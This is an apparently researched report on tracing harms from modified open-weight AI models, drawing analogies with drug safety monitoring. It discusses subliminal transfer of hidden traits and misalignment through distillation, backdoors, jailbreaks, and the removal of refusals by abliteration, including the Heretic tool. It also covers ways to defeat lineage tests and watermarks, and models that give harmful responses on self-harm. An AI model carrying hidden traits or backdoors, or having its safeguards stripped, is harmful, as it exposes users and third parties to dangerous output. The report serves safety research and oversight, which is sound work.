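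In this experiment the student and teacher are siblings, because both come from the same parent and neither contains the other's modifications. A record of which weights a model came from would not show that it had learned from a sibling's outputs. Inspecting the data may not help either. In a replication, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) trained a program to distinguish numbers generated by a teacher with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones, and it did barely better than chance.

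The replication confirmed the effect, which was strongest in Qwen, weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. In the most extreme case, Qwen named Donald Trump in 78 per cent of its answers about politicians after learning from a teacher with that preference, compared with 0.06 per cent after ordinary number training. For a few animals, the preference fell instead of rising. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student may pick up a related trait instead of the teacher's own, so a test for the original trait alone could miss the change.

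The training method matters too. Most of these experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers about animals when given the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9 per cent with no system prompt, close to the original model's 8.9 per cent.

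The effect can still cause harm, since LoRA is common and many people keep the default system prompt. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) showed that a trait can also last through repeated training. They trained a Qwen model to prefer owls, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on numbers the first model generated, and used each copy to train the next in the same way, for ten generations.

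The first teacher mentioned owls in every answer about animals. The rate fell to 55.6 per cent in the next generation and 21.1 per cent in the tenth, while the base model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. When the researchers removed the system prompt, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but measurements of its internal activity still showed the trait. A safety test without the usual system prompt would have missed the trait. The researchers picked two of their three starting models because they produced plenty of usable numbers, so other chains might lose the trait sooner.

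Researchers are still working out how far the effect extends. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports it beyond text-only models, and Vo and colleagues cite a study in which a trait passed between models with different designs through ordinary language but not through numbers. Most of the evidence concerns harmless preferences. Cloud and colleagues also transmitted misalignment, but the newer replications provide little evidence about how reliably dangerous behaviour passes on.

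### When a warning should cover the whole family

People's bodies turn a given drug into much the same metabolites, though in different amounts, so regulators could learn something from a few children's deaths from codeine about the risk to other children.

Fine-tuning is less repeatable than a drug's effect on patients, because the result depends on the modifier's choices and can vary by chance even when two people make the same choices. A harm in one derivative is therefore weaker evidence about other derivatives of the same model than a toxic reaction in one patient is about other patients.

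A derivative is more predictable than a drug in one respect, though, because all exact copies of a model file have the same weights, whereas patients' bodies differ. If one person finds a harm, others who run the same file with the same settings will probably be exposed to it too.

The evidence supports different warnings for different discoveries:

| Discovery | Who needs a warning | Strength of the evidence |
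|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak that works on the parent | Users of all its derivatives, especially merges | Strong, though mostly from models made in laboratories |
| A backdoor in the parent | Users of all its derivatives, and anyone who distilled it | Good for derivatives; mixed for distilled models |
| Weaker refusals after harmless fine-tuning | Anyone who fine-tunes the parent, who should test the result | Strong that it can happen; weak on how much |
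| Emergent misalignment in one derivative | People who used similar data on the same parent or a larger relative | Moderate; results vary between runs |
| A backdoor that someone added to a derivative | Users of that derivative and of models made from it | Good; its siblings have no reason to contain it |
| A hidden trait in a derivative | Anyone who trained a model on its outputs, especially from the same base | Moderate for preferences; limited for dangerous behaviour |

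A family-wide warning is easiest to justify when the parent has the same flaw as the harmful fine-tune. If the parent does not have it, investigators could test a random sample of its other derivatives. Suppose a hub lists 400 fine-tunes of one parent and investigators test 30. If none has the flaw, then by the rule of three, up to about 10 per cent of the family, or 40 models, could still have it. In that case, it would make more sense to warn people who used similar training data than to warn everybody.

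If 24 of the 30 have the flaw, the true share is probably between about 60 and 90 per cent, and investigators should issue a warning for the whole family without waiting to test the other 370. For the homework model, they could start with other models fine-tuned on school lessons, since those are the most likely to have the same problem.

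## Can a modified model be traced to its parent?

A warning for a family of models helps only if somebody knows which models belong to that family. Drug regulators face a version of this problem with biological medicines, which companies make in living cells. No two companies' cells produce the same molecule, so a copy of a medicine, called a biosimilar, is very close to the original but not identical. If one company's version starts to cause immune reactions, investigators need reports that distinguish it from the others.

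### How regulators tell near-copies apart

Under a 2017 FDA policy, each newly approved biological medicine gets a shared name followed by a suffix of four meaningless lower-case letters. Two copies of infliximab, a drug for arthritis and bowel disease, are named infliximab-dyyb and infliximab-abda. The original has no suffix because FDA approved it long before the policy. A report listing only "infliximab" could concern the original or a copy whose suffix the reporter left out.

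The EU relies on the brand name and batch number instead of suffixes. Vermeer and colleagues studied European reports from 2011 to 2016 and found that more than nine in ten identified the product when biosimilars were on the market, but only about one in five gave a batch number.

Even this imperfect system depends on a company that prints the name and batch number on every package and answers to a regulator if they are wrong. The closest equivalent for a modified AI model is whatever description the uploader chose to write.

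### What the hub's records contain

On Hugging Face, an uploader can name a model's parent in the model card, the page that describes the model. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, point out that naming the parent is optional and that no mechanism exists to check the entry. An honest uploader may forget to fill in the field, or a third party may re-upload someone else's model without it.

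The declared links are still enough to trace large families of models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of 1.86 million models and drew family trees from them. One tree starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 146 derivatives over five generations. Granite 3.1 has 18 direct children, of which 13 are compressed copies and five are fine-tunes. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, have children of their own.

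Laufer and colleagues also compared the descriptions of related models, using tags such as task, language and licence. Related models resembled each other more than random pairs did. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent usually resembled each other more than either resembled the parent, because people who fine-tune models tend to make the same changes, such as replacing a long list of languages with English alone. An investigator who guessed a model's parent from its description could easily pick a sibling instead. The comparison covered only descriptions, so it doesn't show whether related models share a harm.

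About two-thirds of all the models had a card describing the model, and a derivative's card was on average roughly half as long as its parent's. About 30 per cent of derivatives had a card whose wording suggests that software wrote it.

Few model cards would help someone investigate a harm. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, in *Responsible AI in the OSS* (2025), examined 456,545 ready-to-use projects that were on Hugging Face in June 2024. Only 15.9 per cent documented any evaluation, and 2.2 per cent documented risks or limitations. Developers who reported evaluations were more likely to document risks. But among 789 models on a popular leaderboard, those with high scores were less likely to have documented risks, perhaps because the ranking rewarded only performance.

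The record is better for popular models, partly because researchers have filled in the gaps by hand. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied 2.2 billion Hugging Face downloads in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. Hugging Face often lacked details of models' parents, training methods and data, so the researchers paid trained annotators to look these up for 2,875 models that accounted for about half of all downloads.

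In that sample, 21 per cent of downloads went to models made by ordinary fine-tuning, 16 per cent to models trained further on large amounts of general data, and 4 per cent to compressed versions. Only 7 per cent went to models modified in two or more rounds. Most of what people download is therefore at most one step from an original model, which makes tracing easier than the largest family trees suggest. Obscure models may have longer histories, and *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation* (Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that less popular models are also more likely to have incomplete documentation.

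### How licence terms disappear

A licence can forbid certain uses of a model, such as surveillance or making malware, and require anyone who modifies the model to pass those terms on. A licence is one of the few ways a developer can impose duties on strangers who modify its work. But the terms are in a text file or a field on a web page, so they reach the next version only if the modifier copies them.

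Laufer and colleagues found that the licence changed in about 15 per cent of 320,065 links between a parent model and its derivative, usually to more permissive terms. Google's Gemma licence restricts some uses and requires anyone who shares a modified model to give recipients a copy of the agreement. When the licence on a Gemma derivative changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains such restrictions.

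*A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed these losses over several generations. The researchers extracted about a million parent-child links from 2,142,823 models on Hugging Face in October 2025. They then picked 1,916 original models with visible use restrictions and checked 133,812 descendants, up to ten steps away, for signs of any such restriction.

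The share of descendants with a visible restriction halved about every 1.31 steps. Starting from 100 per cent, that rate would leave about 59 per cent after one step, 35 per cent after two and 7 per cent after five. A drug's level in the blood falls in the same way, except that the body has to remove the drug, while a restriction disappears if the next uploader does nothing.

Xu and colleagues also asked how often the public record showed which terms applied to a model. They defined the "governance horizon" as the point where the terms are unclear for at least 80 per cent of models, and found it at seven steps from the original. Even one step from the original, the terms were clear for only 38 per cent of models, and at seven steps this fell to 9 per cent. The main cause was missing information, but even a model with a clear licence could have an ancestor without one.

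For comparison, Xu and colleagues looked at PyPI, a library of software packages with machine-readable lists of the other packages they need. Licences there also became less strict over the first two steps, but then roughly levelled off. The two results use different measures, so the size of the gap means little. But the different pattern over successive steps supports the researchers' explanation that modified weights, unlike software, keep no explicit reference to their source.

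They also simulated two remedies. In the first, the hub copied a parent's terms onto models that had none. The seven-step limit did not change until the hub did this for at least half of the unclear models, and the remedy worked reliably only when the hub did it for nearly all of them. Some families had no licence information to copy. In the second, the hub required every model to declare its terms. Enforcing this for three-quarters of the unclear models raised the limit to an average of 19.8 steps. But the simulation assumed restrictive terms wherever the real ones were unknown, so it shows how to complete the record but doesn't show how to make it accurate.

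More information disappears when a model becomes part of an app. According to *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), only 0.4 per cent of software projects that used a model with a special AI licence kept that kind of licence. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that 5.75 per cent (121 of 2,104) of links between a properly licensed model and an application preserved the model's copyright notice. An outsider reading the homework app's published code would probably find no notice that pointed to the model.

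Better records of training data could help investigators find models with the same problem, but only 7.1 per cent of models declare their training datasets in the hub's data fields, according to a figure cited in *Don't Trust the Label* (2026).

Even the licence terms that survive might not bind anyone. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) notes that courts have not settled whether copyright covers model weights, and that it may well not, because copyright requires a human author. This matters less for tracing harm, since an investigator can use a licence as a clue even if a court would not enforce it.

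### Comparing the weights

When the record is missing or doubtful, investigators can examine the model itself, most directly by comparing its weights with those of a possible parent. Fine-tuning usually changes the parent's weights only a little, while two models trained separately from scratch end up with very different weights because each starts with random numbers.

Horwitz and colleagues turned this into a way to draw a whole family tree, which Ogawa and colleagues summarise. It has three steps:

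1. Measure the distance between the weights of every pair of models.
2. Estimate which model in a pair came first from the spread of its weights, in particular how many lie far from the average.
3. Find the tree that connects all the models with the smallest total distance.

Ogawa and colleagues tried a simpler comparison of weights on 25 small family trees of models they had built themselves. The comparison found every parent-child link but did not show which model was the parent. Real families would be harder to trace because they are larger and some of their models are missing.

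An uploader can also lie about a model's parent, for example by claiming that it came from a respected laboratory. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a check for both hidden and false parentage. The check subtracts the child's weights from the parent's and adds the difference to the random weights the parent had before training. This produces a third model that represents what fine-tuning changed. If the claimed relationship is real, the responses of the child and the third model should together account for the parent's responses.

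Shang and colleagues report reliable results for image classifiers, image generators and language models, including after attempts to disguise a model's origin. But the check needs the parent's original random weights, which only its developer is likely to have. Their central proof shows that a true child must pass the check, but it doesn't rule out other models passing too.

### A statistical test of independence

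Two models could in principle have similar weights by coincidence. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, developed a test that quantifies this possibility using the order of a model's hidden units, the small processing elements inside each layer. Anyone can rearrange these units, along with their connections, without changing the model's answers.

Fine-tuning changes a model's units without reordering them, so the 17th unit in a fine-tuned model will probably resemble the 17th unit in its parent. In models trained separately, those two units would resemble each other only by chance. The test makes 99 copies of one model, shuffles the units in each, and measures how similar each copy is to the second model. If the two models are unrelated, there is a 1 in 100 chance that the unshuffled original will be more similar to the second model than every shuffled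 copy is.

Proving a much smaller probability this way would take an impractical number of copies, so Zhu and colleagues also use a shortcut. It matches each unit in one model to the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the matches fall in the same order. They tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with Llama 2's design, and the test found all 69 related pairs. These included pairs with Llemma, whose developers had trained Llama 2 further on 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 was originally trained on. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, came from Llama 2.

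This version of the test requires both models to have the same design, and someone can defeat it by shuffling the units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues built a second version that matches corresponding units before comparing them. It doesn't give an exact probability, but it separated related from unrelated models in all their trials, even after they had retrained entire layers from scratch. It could also identify which layers Meta had reused from Llama 3.1-8B in a smaller model.

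Neither version shows which model is the parent. Two fine-tunes of the same parent also count as related, so a positive result shows that two models belong to the same family, but not that one was derived from the other.

### Using only the answers

The company behind the homework app might refuse to give investigators the file, but anyone can still ask the app questions. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) developed a test for this situation in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*.

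The investigator sends both models the same random, unfinished texts and records the next word, or part of a word, that each one predicts. The texts must not have an obvious continuation, because almost any model would complete a famous quotation in the same way. The investigator then repeats the test with several control models unrelated to the suspect.

Suppose the suspect model agrees with the possible parent on 62 per cent of the texts and with the most similar control on 41 per cent. A statistical test then shows whether the gap is too large to be due to chance. A fixed cut-off would not work because agreement varies with the amount of fine-tuning.

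In trials with more than 600 models from Hugging Face, 90 to 95 per cent of the relationships the test flagged were real, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the real ones. The largest of these models had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading open-weight models. The result also depends on the choice of controls. If they are all very different from the possible parent, an unrelated model trained on similar text could look like a derivative.

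A developer that still has its training data can run other tests. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes tests that can check whether a model was trained independently of the developer's own. It also describes tests that can check whether a piece of text came from a model of that family, but these need either a large amount of text or several models retrained by the developer. The fraud victim's single email would almost certainly be too short.

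### Watermarks

A developer could also mark a model before release so that others can recognise it later. Casper and colleagues describe two places for such a mark, one of which is the procedure that chooses each word of the output. A mark there works when the model runs on the company's own servers, but someone who has downloaded the weights can switch it off.

The developer can also mark the weights themselves, either by training the model to give a particular response to a secret prompt, much like a harmless backdoor, or by adding a faint pattern of changes across the weights. These marks take more effort to remove, but often not much more. Casper and colleagues cite tests in which ordinary fine-tuning, merging and compression could make watermarks for identifying a model's output undetectable. Some marks survive deliberate attempts at removal but are still vulnerable to distillation or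 to several kinds of modification in a row.

No standard test yet compares how well different watermarks survive realistic combinations of changes to a model, so their accuracy cannot be compared with that of the other methods. A watermark also cannot help trace copies downloaded before the developer added it.

### Working out who came from whom

For some warnings, such as one about a backdoor in a derivative, investigators need to know the model's ancestors and descendants as well as its family. Ogawa and colleagues developed a method for identifying them that works without the weights but requires the probability each model assigns to a given answer, which some services provide.

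Fine-tuning a model on a task makes it assign higher probabilities to the examples it trained on, and its children inherit much of this increase. A child should therefore differ from its true parent on only one task, the one used to make it. Suppose somebody fine-tunes an original model on maths, then fine-tunes the result on summaries to make model C. The table shows invented scores for four candidate parents of C.

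| Candidate | How C's probabilities compare | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | Higher by 1.0 on maths and 0.8 on summaries | 0.2 |
| The maths model (true parent) | Higher by 0.8 on summaries | 0.8 |
| A model made from C by training on translation | Lower by 0.6 on translation | −0.6 |
| Another child of the maths model, trained on translation | Higher by 0.8 on summaries, lower by 0.6 on translation | 0.2 |

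The score is the largest increase minus the second-largest increase or the largest decrease, whichever is bigger. The true parent scores highest because only one task has changed. A program then finds the tree with the highest total score across all the models.

On the 25 test trees of seven or nine models each, the method identified the right parent 74 per cent of the time when it used the actual training examples, and 56 per cent of the time when it used similar examples that were not part of the training. A simpler method based on similar outputs reached 51 per cent, and guessing would be right about 17 per cent of the time in the smaller trees. Uploaders seldom share their data, so 56 per cent is the more realistic figure for most investigations, and at that rate nearly half of the links would be wrong.

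The conditions were also favourable. Ogawa and colleagues assumed that the investigator knows the original model and every fine-tuning task, that the collection includes every model in the family, and that nobody has merged models. They propose a way to estimate the original model when it is unknown, but the other assumptions rarely hold on a public hub.

### Two trillion comparisons

Most of these methods compare two models at a time, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of models. For n models there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so two million models make about two trillion. If each comparison took one second, a dozen computers would need more than 5,000 years to finish.

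False alarms would be just as much of a problem. If a test wrongly links one unrelated pair in a million, two trillion comparisons would produce about two million false links. Zhu and colleagues' test could use a stricter threshold, because related pairs gave extremely small probabilities. Tests that rely on outputs have less room to tighten the threshold. Suppose such a test finds 85 per cent of related pairs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of unrelated ones, and only one pair in 1,000 is related. More than nine in ten of its alarms would then be false, even if it had looked accurate in a trial with a more even mix of related and unrelated pairs.

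A hub could check each new upload against a short list of popular parents instead of comparing every model with every other. With 500 parents and 2,000 uploads a day, that is a million comparisons a day, which the same dozen computers could just about manage at one second per comparison. The hub could skip many of these because it can usually tell a model's basic design from its file, and the design rules out most parents.

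The short list would have to include popular derivatives as well as original models, since people often build on those too. If a model's parent is too obscure to be listed, the list would usually still place the model in the right family through a more distant ancestor. Knowing the family is enough to decide whom to warn about a jailbreak that works on the original model. Casper and colleagues consider a map of a whole hub out of reach with current methods but say that a single test of independence takes little computation, which also favours the short list.

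### Merged, missing and hidden relatives

Merged models are harder to trace because they have more than one parent. Casper and colleagues note that most methods for inferring lineage don't account for them and that nobody can yet reliably measure how much each parent contributed. If somebody merges two fine-tunes of the same original, a test would probably still connect the result to that original, but it might not identify which fine-tune introduced a harm. Merges made up only about 1.3 per cent of downloads in 2025 in Longpre and colleagues' sample, so for now this problem affects a small part of what people use.

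Distillation leaves no trace in the weights, so Zhu and colleagues' tests classify a distilled model as independent. That is correct about the weights, but it doesn't show that the model is safe, because distilled models sometimes inherit backdoors or hidden traits from the model they were trained to imitate. Tests that compare outputs might detect the resemblance, but they could not easily distinguish distillation from fine-tuning.

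Uploaders also delete models, and many intermediate versions never leave a company's own computers. If the middle model in a chain of three is missing, a program can at best attach the third model to the first. This places the third model in the right family, but investigators may wrongly blame its maker for a harm that came from the second.

Tracing a model is harder if someone wants to hide its origin. They can shuffle its hidden units, fine-tune it heavily, or add small random changes to its answers. Zhu and colleagues' second test withstands several such tricks, but Nikolić and colleagues tested only models whose makers were not trying to evade detection. A teacher who fine-tunes a model on lessons has no reason to hide its origin, and may have left out the parent's name because the upload form did not require it. A hub could fill in many of these missing names by testing models at upload.

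None of the methods in this section can trace private copies. If someone downloads a model, removes its refusals and runs it at home, investigators have no model card to read, no file to compare and no service to query.

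## Would harms be reported, and could their frequency be measured?

Before investigators can trace a model, somebody usually has to report a harm and name the model involved. Drug regulators can rely on such reports to some extent. Most adverse reactions go unreported, but a patient who falls ill after taking a tablet usually wants help, and the tablet's name is on the box. With a derivative model, by contrast, the user may be the one causing the harm, the victim may never have seen the model, and the model may be running on a home computer.

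### Who is harmed, and who could report it

| Case | Person harmed | Who might report it | What they would know about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A homework app gives a child dangerous diet advice | The user | The child, a parent or a doctor | The name of the app |
| A refusal-removed model on a home computer encourages someone to self-harm | The user | Family, a doctor or a coroner | Nothing, unless somebody examines the computer |
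| A student makes a sexual image of a classmate | A third party | The classmate, a parent or the school | Usually nothing |
| A fraudster uses a model to write emails | A third party | The victim or a bank | Nothing, perhaps not even that a model wrote them |
| An extremist uses a model to plan an attack | The public | The police | The model file, if they seize the computer |

The homework case resembles a drug report because the victim is also the user and has a product to complain about. In the other cases, the link between the harm and the model is weak or missing. For example, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, includes a case in which nude images of students, apparently made with AI, reportedly circulated at a Louisiana middle school. The entry identifies the school but lists the developer only as "unknown deepfake technology developers".

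People who misuse a model have an obvious reason to keep quiet, and so do some injured users. A man who burns himself while following a model's instructions for making an illegal drug will probably see a doctor about the burn but may not mention the model.

Companies that run models on their own servers don't rely entirely on users to report incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3 per cent of incidents and automated monitors detected the rest. Private computers normally have no such monitors, so incidents on them are detected only if people report them.

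### When the harmful reports leave out the name

A signal can still be detectable when some reports don't name the product. In the earlier worked example, 30 of a drug's 1,000 reports mentioned a particular event, compared with 200 of the 99,000 reports for all other drugs. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which divides the first share by the second, was 14.9. Suppose the product is instead a derivative model, and any report that doesn't name it is counted in the comparison group.

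| Which reports name the product | Harmful reports naming it | All reports naming it | Harmful reports in the comparison group | All reports in the comparison group | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 30 | 1,000 | 200 | 99,000 | 14.9 |
| Half of all its reports | 15 | 500 | 215 | 99,500 | 13.9 |
| A tenth of the harmful ones and all the others | 3 | 973 | 227 | 99,027 | 1.3 |

When half of all reports omit the product's name, the PRR barely changes, because the event still makes up 3 per cent of the reports that name the product. When mainly the reports of harm omit it, the event's share drops to 0.3 per cent, only slightly above the 0.23 per cent in the comparison group. The usual rule requires a PRR of at least 2, so an analyst would see no signal.

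If those 27 victims never reported at all, the result would be much the same, with a PRR of about 1.5. The product would meet the whole rule, including its chi-squared test, only if at least six of the 30 harmful reports named it.

Reports of harm from derivatives are likely to go missing in this selective way. Someone who runs a model at home can easily name it when complaining that it crashes or writes bad code, but the victim of a fraud committed with it can't. Grouping reports by parent model would help with the homework app, but not with reports that don't include a model's name.

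### Counting the models

Researchers can more easily count the harmful models that people publish. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) searched Hugging Face for text models whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored" and "abliterated". Abliteration removes a model's refusals by editing its weights directly. By September 2025 the search had found 8,608 repositories, which are folders that usually hold one model each, from 1,303 accounts. That was about 0.4 per cent of everything on the site. These are the figures as first published in October 2025, before the author published a two-page correction in January 2026 (Sokhansanj, 2026).

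The study also gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the modified models and to five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80.0 per cent on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2 per cent. This suggests that the labels help identify models with weakened safeguards, but the search terms also included "roleplay", so some of the 8,608 may still have had their safeguards. A keyword search would also miss any model whose uploader gave it an innocent name.

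Refusal removal has since become easier. In May 2026, NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. One free tool, Heretic, needs two lines of instructions and can finish in a few minutes. Abliteration is only one method of removing refusals, so NPR's figure does not show a fall from the earlier count of 8,608.

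Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, tried to find uncensored models that were not advertised as such. They started with labelled datasets and 1,218 models they had labelled as uncensored, then used the recorded links between models and datasets to infer which other models lacked safeguards. For example, a model made by fine-tuning an uncensored model on a toxic dataset was probably uncensored too.

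The method labelled 11,598 models as uncensored. The researchers tested a random sample of 84 and all were uncensored, so by the rule of three no more than about 4 per cent of the labels are likely to be wrong. The total counts all models that will answer harmful requests, including some original models that never had safeguards, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1. It is therefore higher than the number of models that somebody modified to answer such requests.

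The number of models can also grow faster than their use. One account in Sokhansanj's study, apparently run by a single person, held 1,593 of the 8,608 repositories. More than half of the repositories used a file format designed for ordinary home computers, and several of these may be the same modified model compressed to different sizes.

### Models made to depict real people

Deepfake models are easier to identify because their uploaders often name the person they depict. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a hub for image models. People had downloaded these models about 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Some of the people depicted were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

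The researchers also hand-labelled a separate set of popular models from Civitai and Hugging Face. Of the 2,083 that depicted real people, 96 per cent depicted women. Most deepfake models are small add-ons to a general image model, and an uploader can make one from about 20 photographs in 15 minutes.

It is harder to tell how many of these models people use for sexual images. Only 0.2 per cent of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "nude", but 14.5 per cent had the tag "sexy", and Civitai's rules gave uploaders a reason to avoid explicit tags. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images to check.

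Counts from a single site can also mislead. Under pressure from payment processors, Civitai later banned models of real people. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Anyone who tracked only Civitai would have concluded that the problem had nearly disappeared.

### Evidence of criminal use

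Lin and colleagues looked for services built on uncensored models. They identified 52 among 188 AI applications listed in online directories. They found another 229 applications on GitHub and 32 relevant listings on three underground forums. Experienced forum members taught newcomers to build cheap alternatives to commercial criminal chatbots such as WormGPT, and shared the scripts to do it.

These findings show that criminals want uncensored models and can get them, but not how many crimes the models have contributed to. Lin and colleagues call all 52 web applications malicious, but the services range from help with hacking to erotic role-play, which may be legal between adults, though some of it involved child sexual abuse. Researchers can find a business that sells access to a model because it has to advertise. A fraudster working alone doesn't have to, and so is harder to find.

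The evidence about individual users is weaker. NPR describes a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have asked an "uncensored" AI about the explosives needed to destroy a building. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended Heretic to a person who wanted AI to make scam calls. The chat room member may have been boasting, and nobody knows whether the person on the forum took the advice. NPR also notes legitimate uses, such as security research and police simulations of terrorist attacks, so even a reliable count of users would overstate the number of criminals.

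### Why downloads are a poor measure of exposure

Downloads are the obvious measure of exposure. The repositories in Sokhansanj's study had 43.1 million downloads in total, not much more than the 38.4 million for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a single popular model.

Hugging Face does not publish how many different people downloaded a model. Someone who runs a model on rented computers may download it again each time they start a new machine. An automated test that downloaded the model every hour would add 720 downloads in a 30-day month without adding a user. About a tenth of the repositories in the study had no download figures.

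Other kinds of use make the download count too low. A person can copy a file for friends or get it from another site, and one download can supply an app with thousands of customers. Muah.AI, one of the services that Lin and colleagues describe, reportedly had more than 14,000 active users. If a service of that size ran on one downloaded file, the hub would count only one download.

Analysts could still follow the trend if these errors stayed constant, but they can change quickly. Suppose reports of harm from a model and downloads of it both double in a year. The number of reports per download stays the same, but if all the extra downloads came from automated tests, reports of harm per user have doubled.

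Even an exact count of the people who downloaded an image model would not show how many images they made with it. One person might download a deepfake model and never open it, while another makes thousands of images. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that statistics on the images are unlikely to become available, because people make the images on their own computers.

Much better estimates are possible when a company runs the model. Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's published figures on ChatGPT to estimate how often Americans discussed suicide or self-harm with chatbots, and how often the chatbots responded badly. They assumed other companies' chatbots had similar users and made similar mistakes.

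| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

The number of harmful conversations rose, but any given conversation became less likely to be harmful. Mengesha and colleagues have only medium confidence in these rough estimates. Nobody could make even rough estimates for models that run on private computers with their refusals removed, because no company sees the conversations.

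When the victim is a third party, the number of users may be the wrong denominator. A teenager's risk of appearing in a deepfake depends on what her classmates do, even if she has never used AI. Surveys can measure that risk directly. Hawkins and colleagues cite one in which 15 per cent of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. Repeating such a survey every year would show whether the problem was growing, but not which models were responsible.

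### What incident databases record

Public databases are the closest thing AI has to a national collection of case reports. By mid-2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues, the AI Incident Database listed 1,460 incidents. A monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, listed 9,218. The totals are not directly comparable because the OECD's software groups news articles published within four days of each other, so an incident that returns to the news a week later may be counted twice.

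Mengesha and colleagues describe six conditions that an incident has to meet before it gets into a database:

1. The harm is detectable.
2. Somebody recognises that AI was involved.
3. A record of it survives.
4. The record reaches someone who reports it.
5. The database picks up the report.
6. The incident fits the database's definition.

If half of all incidents met each condition, only 1 in 64 would meet them all. Harms from derivatives often fail the second condition, since a fraud victim who has received a well-written email has no particular reason to suspect AI. Mengesha and colleagues tried to determine whether cyberattacks and deepfake scams were becoming more harmful relative to exposure, and concluded that the data could not support an answer for either.

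Incidents that do reach a database are often recorded without the details an investigator would need. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied how the records assign responsibility. The developer could not be identified in 32 per cent of cases where the person harmed had not chosen to use the system. In 9.4 per cent of all incidents, neither the developer nor the organisation using the system was known. The AI Incident Database has a page that groups incidents under "unknown AI developers".

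Knowing the developer would not be enough to identify a derivative. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compares the fields in two databases. Both record the developer and the organisation using the system, and one also records the system's name, but neither has a field for the model's version, parent or file hash. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adds that the databases lack the activity logs and system details investigators need to work out why an incident happened. If a version of Llama with its refusals removed caused a death, the entry might mention Llama, or just "a chatbot".

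Companies contribute little to these records. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 incidents with the financial filings of the companies involved. The companies had reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents. In half the cases, the company had not disclosed that type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. US law requires these companies to tell investors about important risks, but an anonymous uploader has no such duty.

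In March 2026, the US government's standards agency, NIST, published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which lists "capturing downstream effects of open-weight models" as a barrier to monitoring. The report draws on three workshops with outside experts and federal officials and a review of 87 papers. One participant complained that incident monitoring depended heavily on news coverage. Another pointed out that people can fine-tune models to produce child sexual abuse material, and said that "a lot of orgs are not monitoring for that."

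The NIST report collects opinions and does not measure how common these gaps are. It also leaves open who should do the monitoring. But its participants included people from companies that develop, host and use AI models, so if any of them had a good way to track open-weight models after release, it would probably have come up.

### Ranitidine and the drugs nobody approved

Some warnings about medicines come from laboratory tests rather than from patients. In September 2019, Valisure, an online pharmacy with its own laboratory, petitioned FDA after finding NDMA, a probable cause of cancer, in the heartburn drug ranitidine (Zantac), which had been on the US market for 36 years. Patients could hardly have identified this problem themselves, because cancer can take decades to develop and has many other causes.

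Valisure's main test also greatly exaggerated a real problem. It heated the samples to 130°C, which itself created NDMA, and gave results of around 3 million nanograms per tablet, compared with FDA's limit of 96 nanograms a day. FDA used a cooler method and found far less, though some tablets were still over the limit. It then discovered that the amount increased during storage, especially in warm conditions, and in April 2020 it asked companies to withdraw every ranitidine product.

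Ranitidine had known manufacturers and a regulator that could demand samples. Europe's early-warning system for new psychoactive substances monitors a market more like a model hub. These substances imitate drugs such as cannabis and heroin, and chemists often make them by slightly altering a banned molecule so that the ban no longer covers it. Sellers are often anonymous, and buyers may not know what they have taken.

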